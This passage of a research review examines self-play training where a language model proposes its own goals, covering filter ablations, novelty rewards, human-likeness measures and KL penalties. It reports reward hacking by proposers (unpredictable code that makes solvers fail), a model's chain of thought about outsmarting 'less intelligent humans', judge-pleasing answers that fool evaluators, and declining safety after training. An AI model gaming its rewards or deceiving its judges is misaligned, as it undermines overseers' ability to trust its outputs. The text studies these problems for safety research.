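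They varied three things. The first was whether tasks were filtered before entering the training pool. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, and without it any response the system could parse went in. The second was whether the solver was rewarded for matching Python's real output or for agreeing with the other answers in its group of 16. The third was whether the answer key used to score the proposer was Python's output or the output the proposer claimed. The proposer earned 1 − p, and the formula as they give it has no exception at p = 0, so a task the solver never gets right earns the maximum.

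The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations and repeated them on a "twin" task in a tiny language they had invented. The language has 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Coding accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
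| On | Python's output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python's output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python's output | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python's output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(On the twin task, the interpreter for the invented language takes Python's place.)

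On the coding task, every run with the filter reached 0.67 to 0.71, while every run without it ended under 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. All the runs included a small KL penalty, but it did not prevent the collapse in those without the filter.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on anything, and within about 200 steps they agreed nearly completely and were nearly always wrong. Solvers rewarded for correctness failed because the proposer began writing code whose output depended on the order in which Python happens to store a set, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. No solver can reliably predict such output, so the solver's reward stopped carrying useful information. These programs, a real case of the ambiguity and chance described above, probably also gave the proposer high rewards, since its reward was highest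 when the solver failed.

The twin task separates the two failures because its invented language can't produce ambiguous output. On this task, the solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter, but the solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. The base model had never seen the language, so this second failure doesn't depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

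On the coding task, an unfiltered solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer was scored against the true output than when the proposer supplied its own answers. Pu and colleagues think this is because the better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can agree more easily. But on the twin task, the proposer that used its own claims ended with the lower accuracy, so this effect is less certain than the effect of the filter.

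Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through the filter, using a proposer scored on its own claims and a solver rewarded for agreement. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a broader mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse. Loosening the filter later didn't help. A run that kept it strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through had an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict run.

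Even the strict loop ran short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver mostly practised on old tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

These results are all about accuracy. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the programs resembled anything a person would write, so the run that reached 0.71 could have trained on very contrived code. The filter would have accepted the matrix program above because it runs and gives the same output every time. The twin task also shows that collapse is separate from erosion, since a loop can collapse in a language where the model has no human-like habits to lose. A loop could presumably also keep working while its goals became steadily stranger.

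Applying the result to everyday goals takes some guesswork. A system cannot run "make the kitchen nicer" twice and compare the outputs, so if it proposes such goals, it needs another way to reject those without a clear test of success. Pu and colleagues' evidence suggests that a better reward may not make up for a weak filter.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues report an "uh-oh moment" from the Absolute Zero run with Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, the model wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

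The paper's main text calls this a worrying chain of thought but does not say which role produced it. The full passage in the appendix is about designing a function for others to puzzle over, so it must come from the proposer. It is relevant here because it is the model's own description of a contrived goal, with difficulty given as the reason.

But Zhao and colleagues say only that they saw several such passages. They give no rate, and they don't show what Llama wrote from the same prompt before training. The prompt already asks for a hard puzzle to test someone's IQ, so Llama might well have responded with the same bravado before training. The passage is consistent with a difficulty reward pushing the proposer towards convoluted tasks, but it can't show that the reward did so.

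### What these rewards achieve

The case for these rewards is that solvers trained with them get better at problems people wrote. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter base model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 39.8 to 46.8. A version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best model in the comparison trained on human-curated problems. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

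Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points in maths and 7.54 in general reasoning. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control that rewarded only correct formatting reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on equations, so most of the improvement on equations may have come from better formatting.

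The proposed tasks must have exercised some skills that people care about, since gains of this size on human-written tests would be surprising if the proposers had drifted into pure nonsense. But a contrived task can also be good practice, as scales are for a pianist, so the scores are weak evidence of whether anyone would want the tasks done for their own sake.

Not all of the gain depends on rewarding the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, the 7-billion-parameter base model still reached 45.4, against 46.8 for the full method, so rewarding the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points. In R-Zero, training the challenger accounted for a little over half of the gain, according to the project page's figures given earlier. The Absolute Zero result is encouraging for anyone worried about erosion, because it suggests that removing the proposer's reward might lower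 performance only slightly.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Absolute Zero's training loop using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took 800 questions from different points in training and had both the trained and untrained 7-billion-parameter models answer each one eight times. Later questions were harder and drew longer answers, so the reward works as its designers intended, at least in that the proposer keeps raising the difficulty. The test doesn't show whether the later questions were deeper or just more convoluted, since either would lower the success rate.

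They also tracked entropy, or how unpredictable the model's next token is on average. It fell during training, as it does when models train on fixed problems. It fell less in a 3-billion-parameter run that trained only the solver, perhaps because training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights. In ordinary runs the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's, so its writing kept more variety than the solver's answers. That is mildly reassuring, but entropy would not show whether the proposer was only rewording the same few kinds of task.

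Chae and colleagues also prove that neither role can produce anything the base model gave zero probability. A language model gives every string some probability, so in principle this doesn't rule out any contrived goal. In a second version of the result, outputs that were extremely unlikely under the base model remain rare if training only reweights the model's own samples and takes small steps. The proposer could still come to favour moderately unusual goals.

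Finally, Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with R-Zero's formula, which peaks at a success rate of one half. Entropy, a measure of variety, barely changed, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. R-Zero's formula seems safer in principle because it no longer rewards the proposer for making the solver fail as often as possible, but they did not examine whether it made the questions any less contrived.

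## Rewards for novelty and diversity

A reward based only on the solver's success rate does not account for earlier proposals. If one puzzle about trains earns the full learnability reward, a hundred reworded copies can earn it too. Many designers therefore add a novelty reward, which favours goals unlike those already proposed, or a penalty for goals that resemble each other.

Rewards for novelty and diversity can counter the narrowing that other rewards cause, and so preserve more of the variety in the pretrained prior. They can also push proposals outside the range of human goals, because a proposer can easily produce something new by proposing nonsense. Several experiments in mathematics support the first effect, but there is less evidence for the second.

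### Three ways to score novelty

The simplest method is counting. If the proposer has already written N goals of some type, the next one earns

1 / √(1 + N)

The first goal of a given type gets a reward of 1, and the hundredth gets 1/√100 = 0.1. A proposer therefore gets a total reward of 100 for a hundred goals of different types, but only about 18.6 for a hundred of the same type.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a type of goal. If moving a knife eleven times and moving it twelve times are different types, the proposer can earn the full bonus forever by adding one more move each time. If both count as "moving objects", tidying the counter probably does too, so the contrived goals use up the bonus for tidying.

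Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, used a grid world where a teacher network picks a square and a student has to change what is there. They tried rewarding the teacher for rarely proposed types of goal, but dropped this bonus because it didn't improve performance. Every goal was a square on the grid, so a novelty bonus could spread the goals out but couldn't produce a meaningless one, as it could if the goals were written in language.

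Newer systems often measure distance instead. An encoder, a separate pretrained model, turns each goal into a list of numbers called an embedding, and goals with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, keep an archive of the maths problems their proposer has written, and reward a new problem q for its distance from the nearest one:

novelty(q) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(q, q′) over all archived problems q′

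Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A problem with a similarity of 0.95 to some earlier problem earns at most 0.05, while one whose closest match has a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.6.

A third method compares goals only within the current batch, as R-Zero's repetition penalty does. This needs no archive, but the proposer can reuse questions from earlier batches without penalty.

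### Why the reward pushes outward

A proposer tends to write its most probable goals first, so ordinary goals enter the archive early and are the first to lose their novelty. The reward then favours goals that were unlikely under the pretrained prior.

Suppose all sensible goals lie on a line between 0 and 1. If the archive holds 11 evenly spaced goals, a new sensible goal can be at most 0.05 from its nearest neighbour. With 101 goals, the limit falls to 0.005. A senseless goal at 1.2 is 0.2 from its nearest neighbour in both cases, so it earns four times as much as the best sensible goal at first and forty times as much later.

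Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so they fill up much more slowly. In ten dimensions, halving the gaps between goals takes about a thousand times as many goals. A short run might therefore end long before new sensible goals become scarce.

Meaningless goals are even harder to exhaust. Zhang and colleagues give "fish chicken pick up rainbow" as an example of what random task generation can produce. A vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10¹⁵ five-word strings, most of them nonsense, and a bonus that counts each string separately gives the full reward for every one. Using embeddings may help, because an encoder might put most nonsense in roughly the same region, where the bonus would shrink as goals accumulated. Kwan and colleagues didn't compare encoders, so OpenSIR gives no evidence on how much this matters.

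The effect of a novelty reward also depends on how designers combine it with other rewards. If they multiply it by a learnability reward, an unsolvable goal earns nothing, however new it is. OpenSIR instead adds its novelty score to scores for solvability, solution length and correct formatting, so a problem that gets no solvability reward can still earn something for being unusual and getting long answers.

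### What OpenSIR's novelty reward changed

In OpenSIR, one model alternates between writing and solving problems, starting from an archive containing only "What is 1+1?". The solvability score is highest when about 70% of the solver's answers agree, and zero when less than 50% or more than 90% agree. Kwan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without a novelty term, which they call a diversity reward.

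| | Before training | Without diversity reward | With diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 25.58 | 26.84 | 29.57 |
| General reasoning score | 14.31 | 14.52 | 17.02 |
| Distinct concepts in problems | | 3,328 | 5,914 |

Removing the diversity reward eliminated about two thirds of the improvement in mathematics and nearly all of it in general reasoning. This is good evidence that the reward counters narrowing and that the extra variety helps the solver.

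Kwan and colleagues also plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. With the diversity reward, the problems spread into areas that contained none from GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (competition problems). But people write many kinds of mathematics that neither set covers. The problems they print from late in training include finding a curve from its derivative and working out how far a golf ball travels when hit off a cliff, both of which could come from an ordinary textbook. Such maps also distort long distances, so they can't be used to measure how far the proposer has moved.

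In an odder late problem, a farmer must store ten kinds of vegetable in a warehouse, and the solver has to find the maximum number of containers the farmer can use. The problem is valid and naturally worded, but it's hard to see why a farmer would want to use as many containers as possible.

Human annotators judged fewer than half of the problems valid at the start of training, but 47 of 50 valid at step 200. So the diversity reward did not fill training with invalid problems, probably because the solvability score discouraged them. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum agreement from 50% to 10%, the share of problems whose reference answer matched GPT-5's fell from 71% to 42%. The annotators rated validity, topic and difficulty, but not whether anyone would want to solve the problems.

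A longer run also showed no outward push. By step 300, the problems varied less in topic and difficulty than earlier, and the solver had stopped improving. This single run suggests that a novelty reward can be too weak to offset the pressures that narrow a proposer's range. In another test, runs that started from an arithmetic, geometry or competition problem covered much the same regions of the map, so the pretrained prior may still have largely determined which regions the proposer explored.

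### Varied wording, repeated skills

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that a diversity measure can improve while the questions become more repetitive. When they trained R-Zero for several rounds, its repetition penalty fell, which looked like growing variety. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

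Li and colleagues give two reasons. R-Zero's penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in later rounds. The penalty also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits looks different from one about cars and wheels even if the same equations solve both. (R-Zero's rising 2-gram diversity was misleading for a similar reason, since longer questions raised it.)

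Their own system, R-Diverse, has a code model turn each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with generic variables in place of apples or rabbits. It then compares the program's embedding with those in a memory of earlier rounds. The penalty for repeating old questions is

0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 loses 0.25. A question below both thresholds loses nothing, so making an already unusual question bizarre doesn't increase the proposer's reward. OpenSIR's reward has no such threshold.

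R-Diverse's duplicate rate fell only from 59% to 53%, but the solver still benefited. With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 52.6 in the fifth round. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the code-based comparison.

Comparing programs ignores the story in each task, which is a drawback if the goals are meant to be human-like. Working out a family's grocery bill and counting a knife's trips between drawers could reduce to the same multiplication, and the penalty would then treat them as repeats. The penalty therefore preserves variety in skills but not in purposes. Li and colleagues also caution that the method may not carry over to domains that are hard to formalise, which probably include most everyday goals.

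### Diversity without a novelty reward

Designers can also make a proposer's output more varied by changing how it samples. The crudest way is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tried this with R-Zero in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. At a temperature of 1.5 or more, the proposer couldn't fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

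Their alternative, vocabulary dropout, bans a different random part of the vocabulary in each batch. In the stronger version, each token not needed for formatting has a 25% chance of being banned. Rewards can't override the ban, because banned tokens have zero probability. A particular wording that uses 12 different non-formatting tokens would be available in only about 3% of batches (0.75¹²). This makes it hard for any fixed template to dominate, but the most natural wording is also usually unavailable.

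Without dropout, R-Zero's proposer did most of its narrowing between the first and second rounds, despite the repetition penalty. Measures of overlapping wording barely changed. With the stronger dropout, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4 without dropout. The 4-billion-parameter solver gained one point when dropout banned 15% of tokens but lost 1.8 points when it banned 25%. Dineen and colleagues think the smaller model has less capacity to work around missing words.

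To check whether the extra variety was just nonsense, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini label the problems of suitable difficulty as well-posed or ill-posed. With the 8B models, dropout raised the number of well-posed problems from 465 to 1,112. These were also more varied than the baseline's well-posed problems, so much of the new variety was real. But the well-posed share fell from 91% to 79%, and with the 4B models it fell from 90% to 76%. An ill-posed problem isn't the same as a contrived one, but these figures are the most direct evidence here that a technique for increasing diversity can both widen the range of sensible proposals and produce more faulty ones.

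G-Zero, which rewards the proposer when its hint changes another model's answer, relies on penalties instead. Huang and colleagues subtract 0.03 for every 100 characters by which a hint exceeds 200, so a 500-character hint loses 0.09. They also apply the same kind of repetition penalty as R-Zero. Both penalties can be large compared with the hint reward, which averaged only 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the category, among the question-and-hint pairs they kept for training in the first round with Qwen3-8B-Base (though they kept only the lower-scoring half). But the length penalty doesn't cover the question, and the repetition penalty has the two weaknesses that Li and colleagues found in R-Zero's.

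G-Zero's prompt may do more than its penalties to keep the questions human-like. It calls for requests that "a real user might ask", lists everyday task types, and limits mathematics to roughly one request in six. In that first-round data, 30% of the questions were requests for advice, 17% for writing and 10% for mathematics. This is a plausible mix of human requests, but Huang and colleagues don't report what an untrained proposer would write from the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the reward changed the mix.

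### A language model as the judge of interest

Zhang and colleagues' OMNI replaces a novelty formula with a language model's judgement of what people would find interesting. In the Crafter experiment described earlier, OMNI multiplied a task's chance of selection by 0.001 if GPT-3 labelled the task boring. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when learning progress alone guided the choice and 3 when the choice was random.

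They also tried a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed what to learn next. The agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks learned 2. The random tasks were often far too hard, so this comparison doesn't show how much judging interest helped by itself.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) looks up the archived tasks most similar to a new one, then has a model judge whether the new task is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. This has a clear advantage over measuring distance alone, because a string of random words might be far from everything in the archive and still fail the test.

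However, OMNI never trained a proposer on the judge's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues warn that if someone fine-tuned a task generator this way, the judge might eventually stop being a good guide to what is interesting. They suggest updating the judge with new human ratings as often as necessary.

A judge's errors may be systematic, and a proposer could learn to exploit them. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting and how difficult 18 mathematics problems were. The models' average interest ratings agreed fairly well with people's, but most of the models distinguished interest from difficulty much less than people did. The R² between the two ratings, which is 1 if one perfectly predicts the other, averaged 0.47 for individual people and was about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. Rewarding a proposer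 with one of those models' interest ratings would therefore be close to rewarding it for difficulty. The sample of problems was small, though, and covered only mathematics.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer school maths problems with their reasoning suppressed, using a judge model's verdicts instead of an answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The experiment tested answers rather than goals, but a proposer rewarded for seeming interesting would have a similar incentive to win the judge's approval, whether or not its goals were interesting.

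One response is to ask the judge a narrower question. *RISE* (2026), which trains a model to write questions about images, includes a yes-or-no validity check in the reward. The question must be well-formed, relate to the image, be answerable from it and test the skill it claims to test. This should block some nonsense, but a pointless question about an image can still pass. The judge also shares its weights with the solver, so its standards can change during training. (A later section describes a theorem-proving system that freezes its judge.)

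Using several judges is another option. Mishra and colleagues found that pooled ratings from different models matched the spread of human opinion much better than any single model's ratings did. But in Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge, and training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem. Zhou could measure this failure because the maths problems had known answers. Whether a goal is interesting can't be checked that way, so detecting the same failure in a goal proposer would take new ratings from people.

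## How to measure whether proposed goals are still human-like

People can rate only a small share of the goals a proposer writes during training, so measures that a program can compute are appealing. Most of these measure distance, either from the model the proposer started as or from a set of goals that people wrote.

### Log-probability under the frozen model

The easiest measure to run needs only a saved copy of the proposer from before reward training. The researcher runs each new proposal through this frozen model and adds up the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens. If the average total per proposal falls during training, the proposer is writing goals that the original model would rarely have written.

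The score depends on wording as well as meaning. Every extra token lowers it, so a long goal looks stranger than a short one unless the researcher corrects for length. A change that reverses the meaning may barely affect it. Here are three goals for a household robot, with invented scores:

| Goal | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| Lock the medicine cabinet before the children arrive | −24.0 |
| Unlock the medicine cabinet before the children arrive | −24.3 |
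| Make sure the kids can't get at the pills when they come | −31.0 |

The first goal is only about 1.35 times (e^0.3) as probable as the second, although few parents would accept the second. It is about 1,100 times (e^7) as probable as the third, although the first and third have much the same aim.

Real models make similar errors. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested base models on pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In the hardest pairs, the impossible sentence used a word related to the topic (a car got a parking ticket from "the brake") and the possible one used an unrelated word ("the explorer"). Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. A contrived kitchen goal made of ordinary kitchen words could probably get a good score in the same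 way.

The model's internal activations may be a better guide. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) finds that they reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. But even a perfect estimate of plausibility would miss some distinctions people make. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

A high score from the frozen model doesn't always mean that the goals are human-like. A proposer that only wrote "tidy up the counter" would score very well, so it makes more sense to check whether the scores are spread out like those of human-written goals. The frozen model is also an imperfect record of what people do. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) finds that a model's samples often drift from what it reports as average towards what it reports as ideal.

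### KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence uses the same log-probabilities, but also takes account of how varied the proposals are:

KL = −(average log-probability under the frozen model) − (entropy of the trained proposer)

If two proposers have the same average log-probability, the one with less variety has the higher KL, which corrects part of the problem with the counter-tidying proposer. But KL still measures distance from a model, which may already differ from people.

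The gap that Lu and colleagues found in household tasks shows how misleading this can be. Suppose we sort goals only into household and other. If training raised the household share from GPT-4o's 5% to the human 32%, the KL would be

0.32 × ln(0.32 / 0.05) + 0.68 × ln(0.68 / 0.95) ≈ 0.37

If training instead removed all household goals, the KL would be only ln(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.05. The proposer that came to match people would appear to have drifted about seven times as far as the one that stopped proposing household goals.

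### Games that people invented

Measuring how far proposed goals are from human ones requires a collection of goals that people set. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, built one by placing participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. Each participant explored the room and invented a single-player game with a scoring system. They could then play the game and revise it. The researchers had 98 games left after removing duplicates, unclear games and games that broke the rules.

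People showed common sense in their games without being asked to. They threw balls and stacked blocks, but no one tried to stack balls. The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language and found 126 distinct structures, such as a check that an object is moving and nobody is holding it. The five most common structures made up almost half of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People mostly recombined familiar parts, but they also had many unusual ideas.

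Davidson and colleagues then built a program that writes new games. It starts from random games and alters them piece by piece. To keep the results varied, it groups games into 2,000 categories, based mainly on the kinds of throwing, stacking and sorting they involve, and keeps the game in each category with the highest "fitness", a learned score for human-likeness. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories.

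A hundred new participants each rated nine games without knowing who or what had made them. Three were human games, three were program-made games from the same categories, and three were program-made games from categories with no human example. On seven questions, including how fun and how human-like a game was, ratings did not differ significantly between the human games and the program-made games from the same categories. Participants rated the games from categories with no human example as less human-like, less fun and harder to understand than the human games. In one game from these categories, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that ends up in the bin.

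This study is the best direct test of human-likeness so far, but it has limits. Agreement among the raters was fairly low, so the study could have missed small differences. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of all the games, including the human ones, so the study compares the games' content but not how people would word them. The program also searched specifically for human-like games, whereas a proposer trained on difficulty does not.

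### Training a classifier

The fitness score is a kind of classifier. Davidson and colleagues made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part, then trained the score, which uses 89 features, to rank the originals above the copies. Half of the program's 2,000 games scored higher than the median human game. But even after the researchers allowed for differences in fitness, people rated games from the categories without human examples lower on several questions. A goal can therefore score well on a classifier and still seem odd to people. Games with higher fitness also got lower ratings for creativity, probably because the most typical games score highest.

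A classifier trained to tell a proposer's goals from human ones might succeed almost every time from punctuation or length alone, which would reveal little about the goals themselves. Having one model rewrite both sets in the same style, as GPT-4 did here, should help.

### Distance to the nearest human goal

An encoder can measure how far each proposal is from the closest human-written goal. Because people's goals also differ from one another, this distance needs a baseline. Molinaro and colleagues used one in their potion experiment, although they compared patterns of choice rather than text. They described each person and each model run by features such as how often it repeated a goal. They then compared each run's distance to the closest person with each person's distance to the closest other person. All five models were significantly farther from people than people were from each other.

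Distance in embedding space doesn't show whether people would find a proposed goal interesting, though. Mishra and colleagues had 12 models write 360 competition-style mathematics problems, and the embeddings of these problems tended to cluster in different regions from those of real competition problems. But when 30 people rated valid problems from three of the models, without knowing that models had written them, the average interest rating for each model was between 59 and 63 out of 100.

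An encoder would probably also place "lock the medicine cabinet" very close to "unlock the medicine cabinet". If the human collection is small, sensible goals can look far from anything in it. The other 1,953 of Davidson and colleagues' categories very likely include some games that a person might invent.

### Counting features

A specific feature that researchers count in both human and model goals is easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues sorted 575 human tasks and 1,143 GPT-4o tasks into topics. Music made up 1% of the human tasks and 11–13% of GPT-4o's, depending on the prompt. In rooms that contained another person, 58% of human tasks involved more than one player, compared with 24–29% of GPT-4o's. Anyone training a proposer could count the same features every hundred steps to see whether the rates were moving towards the human ones.

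Comparing proposals with what people write is essential. OpenSIR's concept counts and R-Zero's word-pair diversity (which longer questions inflated) show that the proposals changed, but not whether they became more or less human-like. Counts can also be useful in formal mathematics. A later section covers one from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the share of proposed theorems that join alternatives with "or".

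However, researchers can count only the features they think of, and every rate could match those in human games even if the individual goals made no sense. Throwing balls into a bin and stacking blocks are both common in human games, so the golf-ball game would look normal if researchers counted either feature.

### Asking people

Human ratings can cover wording, interest and acceptability, but raters answer only the question they are asked. For example, raters gave GPT-4o's living-room tasks high scores for fun, but this doesn't show that people would choose those tasks themselves.

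*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found a similar gap with personal goals. Independent raters scored goals on whether they were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Goals written by a language model averaged 4.29, while those people wrote for themselves averaged 3.06. But at a follow-up, people with model-written goals reported less commitment (4.35 against 5.67) and less ownership (4.23 against 5.84). Goals written by another person might feel just as foreign, so the problem may not be specific to language models. Either way, a high quality rating doesn't guarantee that anyone wants to pursue the goal.

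Replacing the raters with a model saves money but adds another risk. The models in Mishra and colleagues' study rated human-written problems much as people did, but on model-written problems even the best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. A judge that works well on human goals may therefore become unreliable as a proposer drifts away from them, when accurate ratings are most needed.

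The measures differ in which of the three senses of "human-like" they can test:

| Measure | Natural wording | Interest to people | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Partly | Weakly | No |
| KL from the reference | Detects change, good or bad | No | No |
| Embedding distance | Weakly | Partly, through topic | No |
| Classifier | Yes, but style can dominate | Depends on its training examples | Only if trained on labels for it |
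| Feature rates | For the features counted | For the topics counted | Only if someone labels harmful goals |
| Human ratings | Yes | Yes, if asked | Yes, if raters know the context |

### Distance is not harm

None of the distance measures shows whether a goal is acceptable, because harmful goals can be close to the prior and harmless ones far from it.

Goals can be useful even when they are unlike human ones, and new mathematics is the clearest case. A conjecture that connects two fields for the first time may be improbable under the pretrained model and unlike any problem in a human collection, and it may be valuable for those reasons. Some well-known computer discoveries are weaker examples. Mishra and colleagues point out that people chose the targets for FunSearch, a system that improved known bounds on the cap set problem, so only its solutions were new. Everyday goals can be odd and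 harmless too. Davidson and colleagues mention a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

Harmful goals can be ordinary. People plan revenge, cheat in exams and take up dangerous diets, and they write about it. If a proposer matched the human distribution exactly, it would propose harmful goals about as often as people do. Molinaro and colleagues note that matching human goal selection isn't always desirable, and say the danger is in ignoring how far a model's goals diverge from people's and in what contexts.

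Distance from the pretrained prior is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal to be harmful. It is still worth measuring because people have mostly tested their filters, judges and intuitions on familiar goals. When proposals move far from those goals, the earlier tests are weaker evidence that the safeguards still work, so someone should check the new goals directly.

### Has anyone tracked acceptability during training?

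No published study seems to have tracked how acceptable a proposer's goals are over the course of its training. The closest work tests how the trained models respond to harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute Zero's method for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards.

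*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed pattern. After Absolute Zero training, attacks succeeded more often against three of four models and slightly less often against the fourth. After R-Zero training, attacks succeeded less often against both models tested, and the success rate against the larger one fell from 19.2% to 12.8%. But both R-Zero models became much worse at resisting reward hacking when tested for it.

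These results concern answers, and a model could become more willing to answer harmful requests without proposing harmful goals. Absolute Zero's proposer, for example, only has to write Python puzzles. *ANCHOR* comes closer to measuring proposed goals because it adds a supervisor model that checks proposed tasks for malicious intent, among other things. But Shi and colleagues' main results measure the trained models' abilities and safety, not how often the supervisor flagged a proposal. A recent survey, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), likewise describes the internal risks of self-play as unreliable training signals and unsafe reasoning by the solver.

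The missing study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could save proposals at regular intervals during training, mix them with human goals and an untrained proposer's goals for the same setting, and have people rate them all without knowing the source. The main difficulty would be collecting enough ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of unacceptable goals from 1% to 3%, the study would need about 760 rated proposals from each of two points in training.

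## KL penalties toward a reference model

A KL penalty reduces the proposer's reward by β times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the proposer as it was before reward training. This penalizes the proposer for making a goal more probable than the reference model does, so a contrived goal needs enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

How well this works depends mostly on β, which the designer chooses. If β is large, the proposer hardly learns to set harder goals. At some values used in published systems, the penalty may be too weak to stop the proposer from setting contrived goals.

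### The penalised optimum

Let r(g) be the reward for a goal g, p₀(g) its probability under the reference model and q(g) its probability under the trained proposer. Training tries to maximise

J(q) = the average, over goals drawn from q, of r(g) − β × ln[q(g) / p₀(g)]

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which distribution does best. Define

q\*(g) = p₀(g) × exp(r(g) / β) / Z

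where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(g) = β ln[q\*(g) / p₀(g)] + β ln Z. When this replaces r(g) in J, the p₀ terms cancel:

J(q) = β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of q from q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the single best distribution.

This is the earlier reweighting formula, with λ stopped at 1/β.

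The formula also shows that a smaller β lets reward outweigh larger differences in probability under the reference model. If one goal's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, it can be exp(0.2 / β) times less probable under the reference model and still be proposed equally often. That factor is about 2 at β = 0.3, about 7 at β = 0.1, and about 485 million at β = 0.01.

### Choosing β in the three-goal example

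In the earlier example, ordinary goals earn 0.2, hard but sensible goals 0.8 and contrived goals 1.0, and contrived goals start with 0.1% of the prior. The penalised optimum then looks like this:

| β | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived | Average reward | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% | 44% | 0.9% | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 0.03 | almost 0 | 11% | 89% | 0.98 | 6.0 |
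| 0.01 | almost 0 | under 0.001% | over 99.999% | 1.00 | 6.9 |

At β = 0.3, the penalty keeps contrived goals under 1%, but more than half the proposals are still ordinary goals from which the solver learns little. At a β of about 0.1, the share of hard goals is close to its maximum.

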